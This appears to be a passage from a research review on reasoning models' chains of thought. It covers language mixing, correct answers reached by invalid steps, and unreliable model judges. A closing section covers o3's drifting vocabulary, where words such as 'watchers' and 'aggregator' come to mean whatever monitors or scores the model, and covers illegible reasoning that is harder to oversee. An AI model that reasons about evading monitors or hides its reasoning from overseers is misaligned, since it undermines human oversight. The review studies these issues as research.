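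A higher score for mixed outputs would not prove that mixing caused it, either. Like R1-Zero's "wait", a phrase in another language may become more common only because it accompanies a useful check, and replacing it with its main-language equivalent might not lower the score.

### Which languages models fall back on

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested more languages than Chinese and English. One test used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from the inhabitants' statements. They translated the puzzles into five languages and varied the number of inhabitants from two to eight. They also used multiple-choice questions on 18 school and university subjects in 15 languages.

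When a question was in English or Chinese, the models mostly reasoned in that language. They mixed languages much more on Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese questions, usually using some English or Chinese. On Arabic puzzles, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 produced reasoning chains with lines in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers were mostly in the language of the question, even when the reasoning was not. DeepSeek reports a similar limitation in R1, which may reason and even answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

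Wang and colleagues measured mixing by identifying the language of each line and calculating the *entropy* of the mix. Entropy is zero if every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread more evenly over several. It generally increased with problem difficulty. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on secondary-school mathematics and 0.39 on university mathematics. Science and technology questions also led to more mixing than humanities questions. Some of this may be measurement error, since language detectors are unreliable on lines full of symbols. But Li and colleagues removed the symbols before counting language switches, and they also found that switches became slightly more frequent as chains grew longer. Harder problems had longer chains.

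Language mixing can also spread when one model is trained on another's outputs. DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on outputs from R1. Wang and colleagues compared three of these with the models they were based on and found that average entropy was higher after the training in every pair, rising from 0.07 to 0.23 in the largest. A model may therefore mix languages because it was trained on another model's reasoning, even if no answer-checking grader reinforced the mixing in its own training.

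Wang and colleagues then used the *logit lens*, which converts a model's internal state partway through its computation directly into token probabilities, as if the computation ended there. The mixture of scripts in these intermediate predictions closely matched the mixture in the written chains, with a consistent bias towards the Latin alphabet. A model that writes English in the middle of a Hindi chain thus seems to be processing the problem partly in English-like terms already. This suggests that the switch is more likely to reflect an existing language preference than a decision to try another language. However, some agreement was expected because the same computation produces the written tokens, so the match doesn't show what causes the preference.

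*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found a similar reliance on English and Chinese in a larger collection of about 14,000 chains from 17 models, with questions in 23 languages. For most of these languages, the models reasoned mainly in English. For Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions, they often reasoned mainly in Chinese, although none of the three languages is related to Chinese or shares its script. Models often switched languages to translate part of the question into a language with more training text, or to quote the question in its original wording. Lin and Jurgens compare this to people who switch into the language they speak better.

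### What happens when a model may use only one language

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues set the probability of every English token outside formulas to zero while QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned about Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85%. If the restriction had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 tries.

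Restricting QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese helped it on another test, Gaokao Cloze, which consists of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. Li and colleagues point out that such questions appear mostly in Chinese in the training text, so the model is probably better at solving them in that language. Without the restriction, it nevertheless kept switching into English, where it was weaker.

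Both results may reflect which language the model handles better on each benchmark, rather than a benefit from mixing itself. Switching into English may help on MATH500 mainly because it lets the model use its stronger language for those problems. With English prompts, where it hardly ever mixed, the model solved 92.6% of MATH500, slightly more than the 90.6% it solved on the Chinese version when free to mix. On Gaokao Cloze it scored 87.7% with Chinese prompts and 84.3% with English ones, and reasoning in Chinese alone beat mixing. The gaps between languages are small, about ten problems on MATH500 and four on Gaokao Cloze, so this explanation needs more support than these scores provide.

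Wang and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that the benefit doesn't come from combining languages. They restricted models that imitate R1 to particular scripts during the reasoning and let them write the final answer freely. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, forcing the model to reason in Latin or Chinese script raised accuracy substantially. Hindi accuracy rose by 44% to 115% of its original level when the model had to use Latin script. Forcing the model to use the script of the question gave the worst results. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing one of them, and adding the script of the question lowered accuracy. If combining languages were the source of the benefit, the models allowed two scripts should have been more accurate than those allowed one.

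Reasoning in a stronger language still helps, and an outcome reward could select for it. Mixing would then be a stage on the way to reasoning entirely in that language. This would fit the near absence of Chinese in English chains. It would fit the English technical terms less well, because a model can use "Pythagorean identity" in Chinese sentences throughout training without switching the rest of the sentence to English.

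### Is forced decoding a fair test?

Blocking tokens is a crude way to keep a model in one language. By the time the English word "undefined" is the most likely next word, the model has already written half of a Chinese sentence leading up to it. The restriction removes that word, so the software has to choose from the others. The model then continues from text it would seldom have written without the restriction, and any resulting mistakes look like evidence that English was useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may itself lower performance.

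To test how much this matters, researchers could run a control that blocks some common Chinese words with good Chinese synonyms, about as often as the original restriction blocked English words. If accuracy still fell by several points, the original loss on MATH500 would have little to do with language. If accuracy stayed the same, the case that using English helps the model would be much stronger.

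The restriction raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze and on the Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, so any damage from blocked tokens there must have been smaller than the gain from using a better language. But blocked tokens could still account for part of the 5.6-point drop, and perhaps most of it.

Training a model to stay in one language is a gentler intervention, because the model can learn to phrase its sentences differently. DeepSeek tried this with its language consistency reward and saw a slight drop in performance. By contrast, mixed chains were less accurate in an experiment by Xie and colleagues. Li and colleagues mention this experiment but give it little weight because it used a smaller model and a single set of logic puzzles. But those were knights-and-knaves puzzles, the same kind on which Wang and colleagues found no advantage in combining scripts.

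### Choosing when to switch

If some language switches help and others hurt, a program that could tell them apart should improve accuracy, and Li and colleagues built one. At each point where QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages, they generated the rest of the output both with and without the switch. They did the same where the model nearly switched. A switch counted as helpful if only the version with it reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if it made no difference.

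For Gaokao Cloze, the experimenters collected 2,670 such switches, of which about 76% were neutral, 14% helpful and 10% harmful. The helpful and harmful shares probably overstate how much the language mattered, because changing any single token can alter the rest of a long chain of reasoning. Replacing one Chinese word with another would also make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. The excess of helpful switches over harmful ones, about 4 percentage points, is more informative.

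Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small neural network that makes predictions from a larger model's internal state, to predict whether switching languages would help. During reasoning, the probe could block a switch that the model was about to make or force one that it was not. The probe raised accuracy by 1.62 points on average on MATH500 and by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze. Two thirds of its interventions on Gaokao Cloze pushed the model towards English, although Chinese gives better results on that benchmark overall. Li and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned something subtler than which language to prefer.

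The gains are too small to establish that. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the problems, testing on a fifth of them each time. For Gaokao Cloze, that is about 24 problems, so the gain of 2.92 points is less than one additional correct answer per test. The results also varied a good deal between divisions, with a standard deviation of 2.12 points. The score for how well the probe distinguished helpful from harmful switches on Gaokao Cloze was nearly zero, so the improvement is hard to attribute to that ability. A probe trained on Gaokao Cloze raised accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME by 3.33 points, or one problem.

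Li and colleagues conclude that mixing is "a strategic reasoning behavior", but their experiments support a weaker claim. Some switches change the outcome, though most don't, and the model's own choice of when to switch helps on some kinds of problem and hurts on others. In terms of the three routes by which odd text can spread, mixing is probably a combination of text that helps and text that makes no difference.

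### Which kinds of mixing go with correct answers

Lin and Jurgens used statistics instead of interventions. They measured several features of mixed chains and estimated how each was related to the chance of a correct answer, controlling for model, language and question. The *density* of switching is the probability that a word is in a different language from the word before it. The *balance* of languages is how evenly the whole text is divided between them. A chain whose first half is in Hindi and whose second half is in English is balanced, but its density is close to zero.

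Lin and Jurgens did this for two collections of reasoning chains. The first had about 7,000 chains from models that mixed languages spontaneously. The second had 80,532 responses from three models and 120 versions of them that Lin and Jurgens had trained further. The questions for the second collection were in seven languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Hindi.

| Feature of the chain | Spontaneous mixing | Original and further-trained models |
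|---|---|---|
| Dense switching | No significant relation | Fewer correct answers |
| Accurate use of words across languages | More correct answers | More correct answers |
| Natural-sounding switches | No significant relation | Slightly fewer correct answers |
| Irregularly spaced switches | Fewer correct answers | Slightly more correct answers |

In the larger collection, a balanced mixture of languages was also associated with correct answers, as was reasoning mainly in English. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high when the chain of thought was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the language of the question. This was the strongest association reported for that collection, and it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of reasoning language matters more than the freedom to combine languages.

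The relation between dense switching and wrong answers is weaker evidence than it may appear. It was absent in the collection of spontaneous chains, which resembles ordinary use more closely. The relation for irregular spacing changed sign between the two collections, so results of this kind seem to depend heavily on the choice of models and languages. These figures also don't establish causation. A model that is stuck may start switching back and forth, which would make dense switching a symptom of failure. The full switches that Li and colleagues observed when QwQ-32B-Preview was stuck would produce the same kind of correlation.

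Lin and Jurgens did test one intervention, training models on six kinds of examples. Examples of reasoning that mixed languages well had almost no significant effect on how the models mixed them. Translation exercises with no reasoning in them had more effect. They led to more accurate switches between languages and more reasoning in English, and they raised accuracy by 2.26 points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. A model that translates better presumably loses less of the question when translating it into its stronger language.

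### Traces of human typing

Some mixed text looks as if models learned it from people who were writing quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2 and other recent open models occasionally put a few Chinese characters into English reasoning. The characters usually make sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least") in the middle of a deduction. Now and then they make no sense but sound exactly like characters that would. One chain contained 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound on a Latin keyboard and picking the right character from a list, which makes this mistake easy. Language models don't use a keyboard, so they most likely learned the mistake from text by people who made it.

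This is good evidence against the idea that the Chinese words belong to a compact code that the model developed during training, because other people's spelling mistakes would serve no purpose in a code optimised for solving problems. It is weaker evidence that the model is imitating the working notes of bilingual mathematicians, since people make the same mistakes in chat messages and forum posts. Such errors are also rare, and a handful of examples can't show how much of the mixing comes from copying human writing.

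A habit copied from human writing can still become more or less common during training, so imitation is compatible with selection by the reward. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with both a language consistency reward and a penalty for long chains, so the remaining Chinese words persisted despite training that discouraged them. They may be too rare for that training to affect, because one Chinese word in a chain of several thousand barely changes the share of words in the target language. Cruder language consistency rewards leave much more text in other languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that one comparison model still filled its reasoning with Chinese and English when it was supposed to use the target language.

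### Mixing in a newer model

Models developed outside China also mix languages. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, and found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety report released with the model, gives figures of 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore about 34 times the rate for GPT-5.

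That is close to the 0.48% share of non-Chinese text that Li and colleagues measured in QwQ-32B's answers to Chinese problems, though the tasks and counting methods differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale. But GPT-5.3-Codex put foreign words into otherwise English reasoning, which the earlier Chinese models almost never did on MATH500. A preference for English can't explain these foreign words. The count also leaves out French, Spanish and every other language written in the Latin alphabet, so there may be more mixing than it shows.

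Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for the English ones, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops. Earlier research found similar patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview, which borrowed sensible terms in ordinary passages and changed language altogether when it was stuck. The increase since GPT-5 is not enough to show that the outcome reward is responsible, because successive models can also differ in their pre-training text, example chains and training tasks. A sudden run of foreign words might still help reveal that a chain has gone wrong, although the sensible substitutions would cause false alarms.

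## How often does a correct answer follow from wrong steps?

A chain of thought can be entirely in plain English and still contain wrong steps. If its final answer is right, the output is a false positive. How often false positives occur depends partly on how easily a model can reach the right answer without sound reasoning.

### Guessing the answer

Suppose that a model reasons validly in a share $v$ of its attempts, and that valid reasoning always leads to the right answer. In its other attempts it guesses, and a guess is right with probability $g$. The share of its correct answers that are false positives is then

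$$\frac{(1-v)\,g}{v+(1-v)\,g}$$

If $v$ is 40% and the question has four options, the model gets 40% of its answers right by reasoning and another 15% by luck. So 55% of its answers are correct, and 27% of those are false positives. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, luck adds only 0.06 percentage points, and false positives make up 0.15% of correct answers. The same formula gives these shares for stronger and weaker models:

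| Attempts with valid reasoning | Two options | Four options | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 43% | 27% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 0.9% |

The calculation leaves out every kind of invalid reasoning except guessing, and it assumes a guess is equally likely to land on any possible answer. Real guesses are often better than that, so a wide range of possible answers doesn't guarantee a low rate of false positives. If a model can narrow an AIME answer down to ten plausible numbers, $g$ is 0.1, and with $v$ at 40% the share of false positives rises from 0.15% to 13%.

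The rate should also rise with difficulty, because a model reasons validly less often on hard questions. An early hand count in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) fits this. For a 62-billion-parameter model on MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from, the false-positive rate was below 5% on the easiest of five levels and 30% on the hardest, with an average of 8%. The researchers also sampled 256 answers per problem and estimated that when only one was correct, it was a false positive 30% of the time.

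Correct answers that follow from wrong steps matter for GRPO, which gives a correct answer the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group. Many developers avoid part of the problem by discarding questions that the starting model answers correctly less than 20% of the time. But a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so this filter keeps multiple-choice questions that the model cannot solve. About a quarter of R1-Zero's training questions were multiple choice.

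Blind guesses are no more likely to be right after one way of reasoning than another, so rewarding them causes only random drift. A shortcut that beats chance is more worrying because it earns more reward than guessing, so training can spread it.

### Other routes to a lucky answer

Errors can cancel each other out. In *ContextRL* (2026), Lu, Ma and colleagues trained a model that reads images and text. When asked how many horses were in a picture, the model missed one on the far left, described a nonexistent one in the lower right corner, and gave the correct total of four.

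An error may also have no effect on the answer. Another question in the same study shows two pairs of magnets. The magnets in each pair are 4 cm apart, and the question asks whether the force between them is greater in Pair 1, greater in Pair 2 or the same in both. The model writes that in Pair 1 a north pole faces a south pole, so the magnets attract. But in the picture, two south poles face each other, so the magnets repel. The model then notes that the distances are equal and that Pair 2 includes a much larger magnet, and correctly concludes that the force is greater in Pair 2.

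The model's claim about the poles is false, but its argument from size and distance works without it, because the question is about the strength of the force, not its direction. Lu and colleagues write that the model reached this answer "only serendipitously", which seems too harsh.

A model may also remember the answer, or recognise the type of problem and give the answer that usually goes with it. Kambhampati, who reviewed the *Nature* paper on R1, thinks reasoning models mostly do something like this. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* he calls it "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain helps by making the right answer easier to retrieve, which it can do without being valid. False positives can also occur without an outcome reward. When his laboratory trained a model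 only on correct reasoning, it still sometimes wrote an invalid chain alongside a correct solution.

Kambhampati presents this as a working hypothesis. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. That model solved a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026. Simple recall can't explain the solution, because nobody had written the answer down, but retrieving and recombining familiar steps might explain more.

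### Shortcuts in competition mathematics

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for illogical shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. They tested six models on 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers, which ruled out yes-or-no questions, and kept only the responses with correct answers. A judge model picked out the steps each argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers then reviewed the flagged responses by hand. A step counted as an illogical shortcut only if it was clearly illogical and the response included no acknowledgement of this.

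In one problem, the task is to find every positive whole number $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Only $n = 1$ works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, found an example for $n = 1$ but swapped two of the values when writing them down. For $n = 2$, it tried $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ and rejected them because the left side is 14, which is not four times a square. It then concluded, citing "careful examination of the constraints", that there were no solutions for any $n$ of 2 or more.

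The model had examined one case, but a proof has to rule out infinitely many. For $n \geq 3$, one proof shows that $a$, $b$ and $c$ would all have to be even. Halving them would give a smaller solution, which could be halved again without end, and this is impossible for whole numbers. The case $n = 2$ needs a similar argument using divisibility by 3. In a separate conversation, the same model classified its own step as an obviously invalid deduction.

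The shortcut works because "no further solutions" is often the right conclusion when small cases fail, so an outcome reward could reinforce the shortcut. But the three models trained with RLVR took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than three comparable models without that training. This is evidence against outcome rewards generally making reasoning less valid, though it isn't conclusive, because the trained models were also better at the problems and may have needed shortcuts less. For example, the RLVR-trained R1 solved 172 of the 215 problems, compared with 81 for DeepSeek-V3.

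Shortcuts also cluster on particular problems. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new answers to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one again, compared with 18.8% overall. Some problems seem to produce false positives in many models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions on which every correct answer from a baseline model was a false positive, and tested stronger models on them. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are high because the researchers chose questions prone to false positives, so they are a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

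A correct answer can be lucky even when the steps given for it are valid, and a count of wrong steps would miss such cases. Arcuschin and colleagues also asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always said no, correctly, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 63% of its attempts, and argued in one of them that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A bias towards "no" would explain both answers, so the sound argument may have had little to do with the correct one. Such biases affected 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

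### Counting steps and counting solutions

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often an outcome reward reinforces wrong steps. They took 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to questions from a widely used RLVR training set, with the model's thinking mode switched off. They split each solution into steps and had a model judge every step. Their published counts cover 997 of the solutions:

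| Final answer | Solutions | Solutions with no wrong step | Steps | Steps marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 388 | 194 | 1,928 | 350 (18.2%) |
| Wrong | 609 | 18 | 3,252 | 1,630 (50.1%) |

By this count, half of the solutions with correct answers contain at least one wrong step. GRPO would reinforce all 350 of those wrong steps. It would also discourage the 1,622 steps that the judge marked right in solutions with wrong answers, or 49.9% of the steps in those solutions. Not all of these 1,622 steps are useful, because the judge was instructed to assume that everything before the current step was correct. A correct calculation that uses a wrong number from two lines earlier therefore counts as right.

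*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these figures. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and found that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare for every model. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to be right by accident.

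Correct answers came with flawed reasoning much more often when models had to choose the better of two responses. In one example, a model and a human annotator preferred the same account of the French Revolution for different reasons. The annotator preferred it because the other account contained historical errors, while the model praised its structure and wrote that both accounts were factually correct. Among correct choices, the share with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

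If the model had sound grounds for 59% of its choices and guessed blindly between the two options for the rest, guessing alone would produce a rate of 26%. But guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound if its main points resembled the human annotator's, and a model can prefer the right response for good reasons the annotator didn't mention. The true rate of unsound critiques may therefore be lower.

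The two results for mathematics can both be true, because the studies differ in several ways. MATH-500 is easier: Qwen3-8B solves 87% of it but solved only 39% of the questions in the sample of 1,000. The studies also count different things. One bad step in a solution of five stops it from counting as flawless, but a judge who assesses the argument as a whole may still accept it. Finally, the step judge saw only the current step and the ones before it, so an error counted even if a later step corrected it.

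Guessing can't explain many of the wrong steps, because the questions in that training set have whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. Most of these steps are more likely to be errors that the model corrected or that did not affect the answer, along with some mistakes by the judge.

### Counts that people checked

The best evidence comes from Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions, none of them multiple choice, from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated the errors in all of them, so GPT-5.5 also assessed its own solutions. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label.

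Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, or 16%. Yeadon and colleagues then sorted these by the part the error played. They also had eight models look for errors in the same solutions, with and without the correct answer to hand:

| The false step | Solutions | Average share of judges that noticed an error, without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonged to an abandoned attempt, or was later repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% |
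| Was a side claim that the answer did not need | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| Was a slip in calculation that did not change the answer | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| Undermined the main argument | 2 | 88% | 56% |

The rate therefore depends heavily on which errors one counts. Leaving out abandoned and repaired errors reduces it from 16% to 10%. Counting only broken main arguments reduces it to 1.3%, much closer to the result for MATH-500.

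Both flawed arguments led to answers that were easy to get right by accident. One question asked, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency also falls. The other question asked how many values in a physical theory lie below 14. The model wrongly deduced that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both are below 14 and the count was still right.

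These numbers are uncertain. The physicists and the debating models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author decided the final label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The researchers also examined 99 questions closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. On those questions, an answer-checking grader may reward only the outputs that reproduce the mistake.

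Researchers use different criteria to decide when a solution with a correct answer is a false positive. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) allows annotators to ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer, but it counts a solution as a false positive if it reaches the answer without essential steps. Yeadon and colleagues count minor false statements but excuse missing derivations. The same solution can therefore be a false positive under one rule and not the other.

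*ContextRL* reports a count from a training run. Lu and colleagues generated about 230,000 outputs and had a model judge compare each with a full reference solution. A larger model then checked the rejected outputs. These checks identified 20,600 outputs with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, or 8.9% of all outputs and, by a rough calculation, about 15% of those with correct answers. People inspected 1,000 of these cases and confirmed an error in 95.8%. They did not inspect the outputs that the judge had accepted, which may contain more such cases.

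Lu and colleagues also tested whether false positives harm a model that learns from them. They used SFT, with false positives as up to 30% of the examples. At 30%, scores on two tests of visual mathematics were 1.6 to 1.8 points lower than with no false positives, but scores on a test of fine detail in images did not fall. The effect could differ in reinforcement learning, because there the model keeps generating new outputs from what it has learned.

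### How reliable are the model judges?

Most large counts depend on a model's verdict, and such verdicts were often wrong in the study of physics solutions. When they weren't given the correct answer, the eight judges reported an error, on average, in 52% of the flawed solutions with correct answers and in 35% of the solutions without errors. At these rates, a judge would flag about 57 of the 154 solutions with correct answers (37%), although only 24 have errors. About 45 of the 57 would be false alarms.

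The judges differed widely in how often they reported errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported errors in 95% of all solutions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged only 4% of the sound ones. A published rate of wrong steps can therefore depend as much on the judge as on the model that wrote the solutions.

Giving the judges the correct answer made them much better at noticing errors in solutions with wrong answers, but not in solutions with correct ones. Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that the wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions in which they reported an error fell by 66 percentage points. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had earlier located the false step exactly, it now accepted the whole solution. The judges were relying heavily on whether a solution's answer matched the one they were given, even though their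 instructions warned that a correct answer can follow a false step.

The judge of Qwen3-8B's steps also had the correct answer, which would tend to make it overlook errors in correct-answer solutions. False alarms would have the opposite effect. If the judge wrongly marked one sound step in ten, 41% of flawless five-step solutions would appear to contain an error. Xie and colleagues report that a judge agreed with people on 89.3% of items in another task, deciding whether solutions met particular criteria, but they give no such figure for judgments of individual steps. The 18.2% is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

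Scores for whole solutions have similar problems. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, tested 14 models on 150 puzzle-like mathematics problems. They found that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) came with reasoning that scored 3 or less out of 10, and they call these lucky guesses. But their formula deducts up to five points for an early error and up to three for a solution much longer or shorter than the reference, so a ten-step solution whose only mistake is in the first step could score as little as 1. The best of their candidate judges had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores, so it accounted for only about 41% of the variation in them.

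A full reference solution seems to help a judge more than the correct answer alone. In *ContextRL*, a 32-billion-parameter judge caught 46% of known false positives with no reference, 50% with the correct answer and 82% with a full solution. But the comparison is biased towards the full solution, because Lu and colleagues built the test from outputs that the same judge had already rejected when given that solution. The 82% therefore partly measures how consistently the judge repeats its own verdict, and it reversed that verdict on the other 18%.

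## Do trained models write reasoning that nobody can read?

Readers can find a wrong step in a chain of reasoning only if the chain makes enough sense to check. Even chains that switch between English and Chinese can usually be checked. The strongest evidence that training can produce much harder-to-follow reasoning comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

### The vocabulary of o3

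Some of o3's chains contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which are English words with no grammar and no obvious connection to the problem. Apollo Research and OpenAI compared how often each word appears in the chains and in ordinary web text, and found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the chains. The odd words were more common on graduate-level science questions than in tests of whether the model would deceive its overseers, so prompts about AI safety can't be the main cause.

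How often the word appears in the reasoning depends on how rare it is in ordinary text. If "overshadow" makes up one in ten million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate is about one in every 170 words. If it makes up one in a hundred million, the rate is about one in every 1,700. In either case, a reader would see the word repeatedly in a long chain of reasoning.

OpenAI first trained o3 to solve problems and later trained it on safety. In March 2026, it published an analysis of copies of the model saved during the first stage, which it calls capabilities-focused training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in that stage but became more frequent, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or scoring the model instead of something in the task. This is *semantic drift*, a gradual change during training in what words mean in a model's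 chains. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot it, presumably because a familiar word in a new sense is harder to notice than a string of nonsense.

"Redwood" also seems to have acquired a looser meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but METR, which tests AI models, found that GPT-5 sometimes credited it with tests that other organisations had written. OpenAI suggests that the model uses the word for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five test scenarios that OpenAI examined most closely, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", and in one of them it appeared about once every 2,900 tokens.

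The usual meaning of "watchers" may have changed partly because the model reasoned more about oversight late in training. A word's usual meaning can shift with the topic, as "bank" does between texts about money and texts about rivers. "Watchers" is also a fairly natural word for people who watch. "Aggregator" is better evidence of drift, because few English speakers would use it for a grader without explaining it.

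The loops, in which o3 repeats a word such as "disclaim" or "illusions" many times, seem to come largely from the later safety training, which included SFT on example chains. That surprised researchers, who had expected imitation of examples to make the chains more orderly. Chains from before the safety training are less odd. They include the phrase "Myself want to pass" and a concern that somebody might "inspect vantage of conversation", but a patient reader can work out roughly what these mean. The most quoted samples of o3's reasoning are therefore poor evidence of what an outcome reward does by itself. The shifts in meaning are better evidence, because they arose while OpenAI was training the model to solve problems.

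Similar language appears in METR's samples from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One GPT-5 chain includes the complete sentence "Ear illusions." These models may share a base model with o3, or OpenAI may have trained them on o3's chains. Either way, they could have inherited the vocabulary from o3, so we can't count them as separate cases of training producing it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the hosting problem

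For a while, DeepSeek-R1 seemed to show that the problem extended beyond OpenAI's models. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose gave R1 100 graduate-level science questions with the answer choices removed and sampled three outputs for each. GPT-4o then scored the chains of thought for illegibility. Many received high illegibility scores, and some were complete gibberish.

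R1's parameters are public, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Jose's requests had gone to a host called Targon. Another researcher later ran the same code with a different host, Novita, and got very different results:

| | Targon (original test) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Chains scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
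| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The accuracy figures help to show which host was running R1 properly. Novita's version did better than Targon's, but it should have done worse if Targon's had been the faithful one and its strange text had been useful. Of the 60 Targon chains that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in wrong answers. On the questions where Targon's chains averaged at least 7, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Those questions were harder than average for Novita too, so difficulty explains some of the failures, but not the gap between the hosts.

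The exact fault is unknown. Hosts often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, but both companies seem to have used the same 8-bit format, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. Small errors in running a model can have large effects on a long chain, because the model continues from text that includes each odd token. A third host, Azure, often returned outputs with no final answer, apparently because the chain had used up the available space.

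Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the hosting problem undermined some of his claims. He added that the judge had also given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. He still thinks that models may get some use out of text that people can't read, even if readable text would work better. In a separate analysis of 100 questions, with 100 samples each, he had found almost no overall relation between legibility and correctness, although more legible reasoning was correct more often on some questions and less often on others.

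A faulty deployment can therefore look like an effect of training. Anyone who finds gibberish in an open model can first check that the hosted copy reproduces the developer's published scores. Jose's mean score of 4.59 for R1-Zero is doubtful for the same reason. A score can fall by two points with a change of host, so although 4.59 is barely worse than the original 4.30 for R1, the comparison can't show that DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 more readable achieved very little. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) still cites Jose's original finding as evidence that reasoning models drift, without discussing the rerun.

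### Is drift the default?

Researchers agree that o3's chains of thought are strange but disagree about what this implies for other models. Some who have studied o3's training closely argue that an outcome reward leads to semantic drift by default. They reason that nothing in the reward keeps words tied to their usual meanings, so those meanings will shift unless the developer prevents it. They do not claim that models invent a new language from nothing, and they think that countermeasures that take little effort probably exist.

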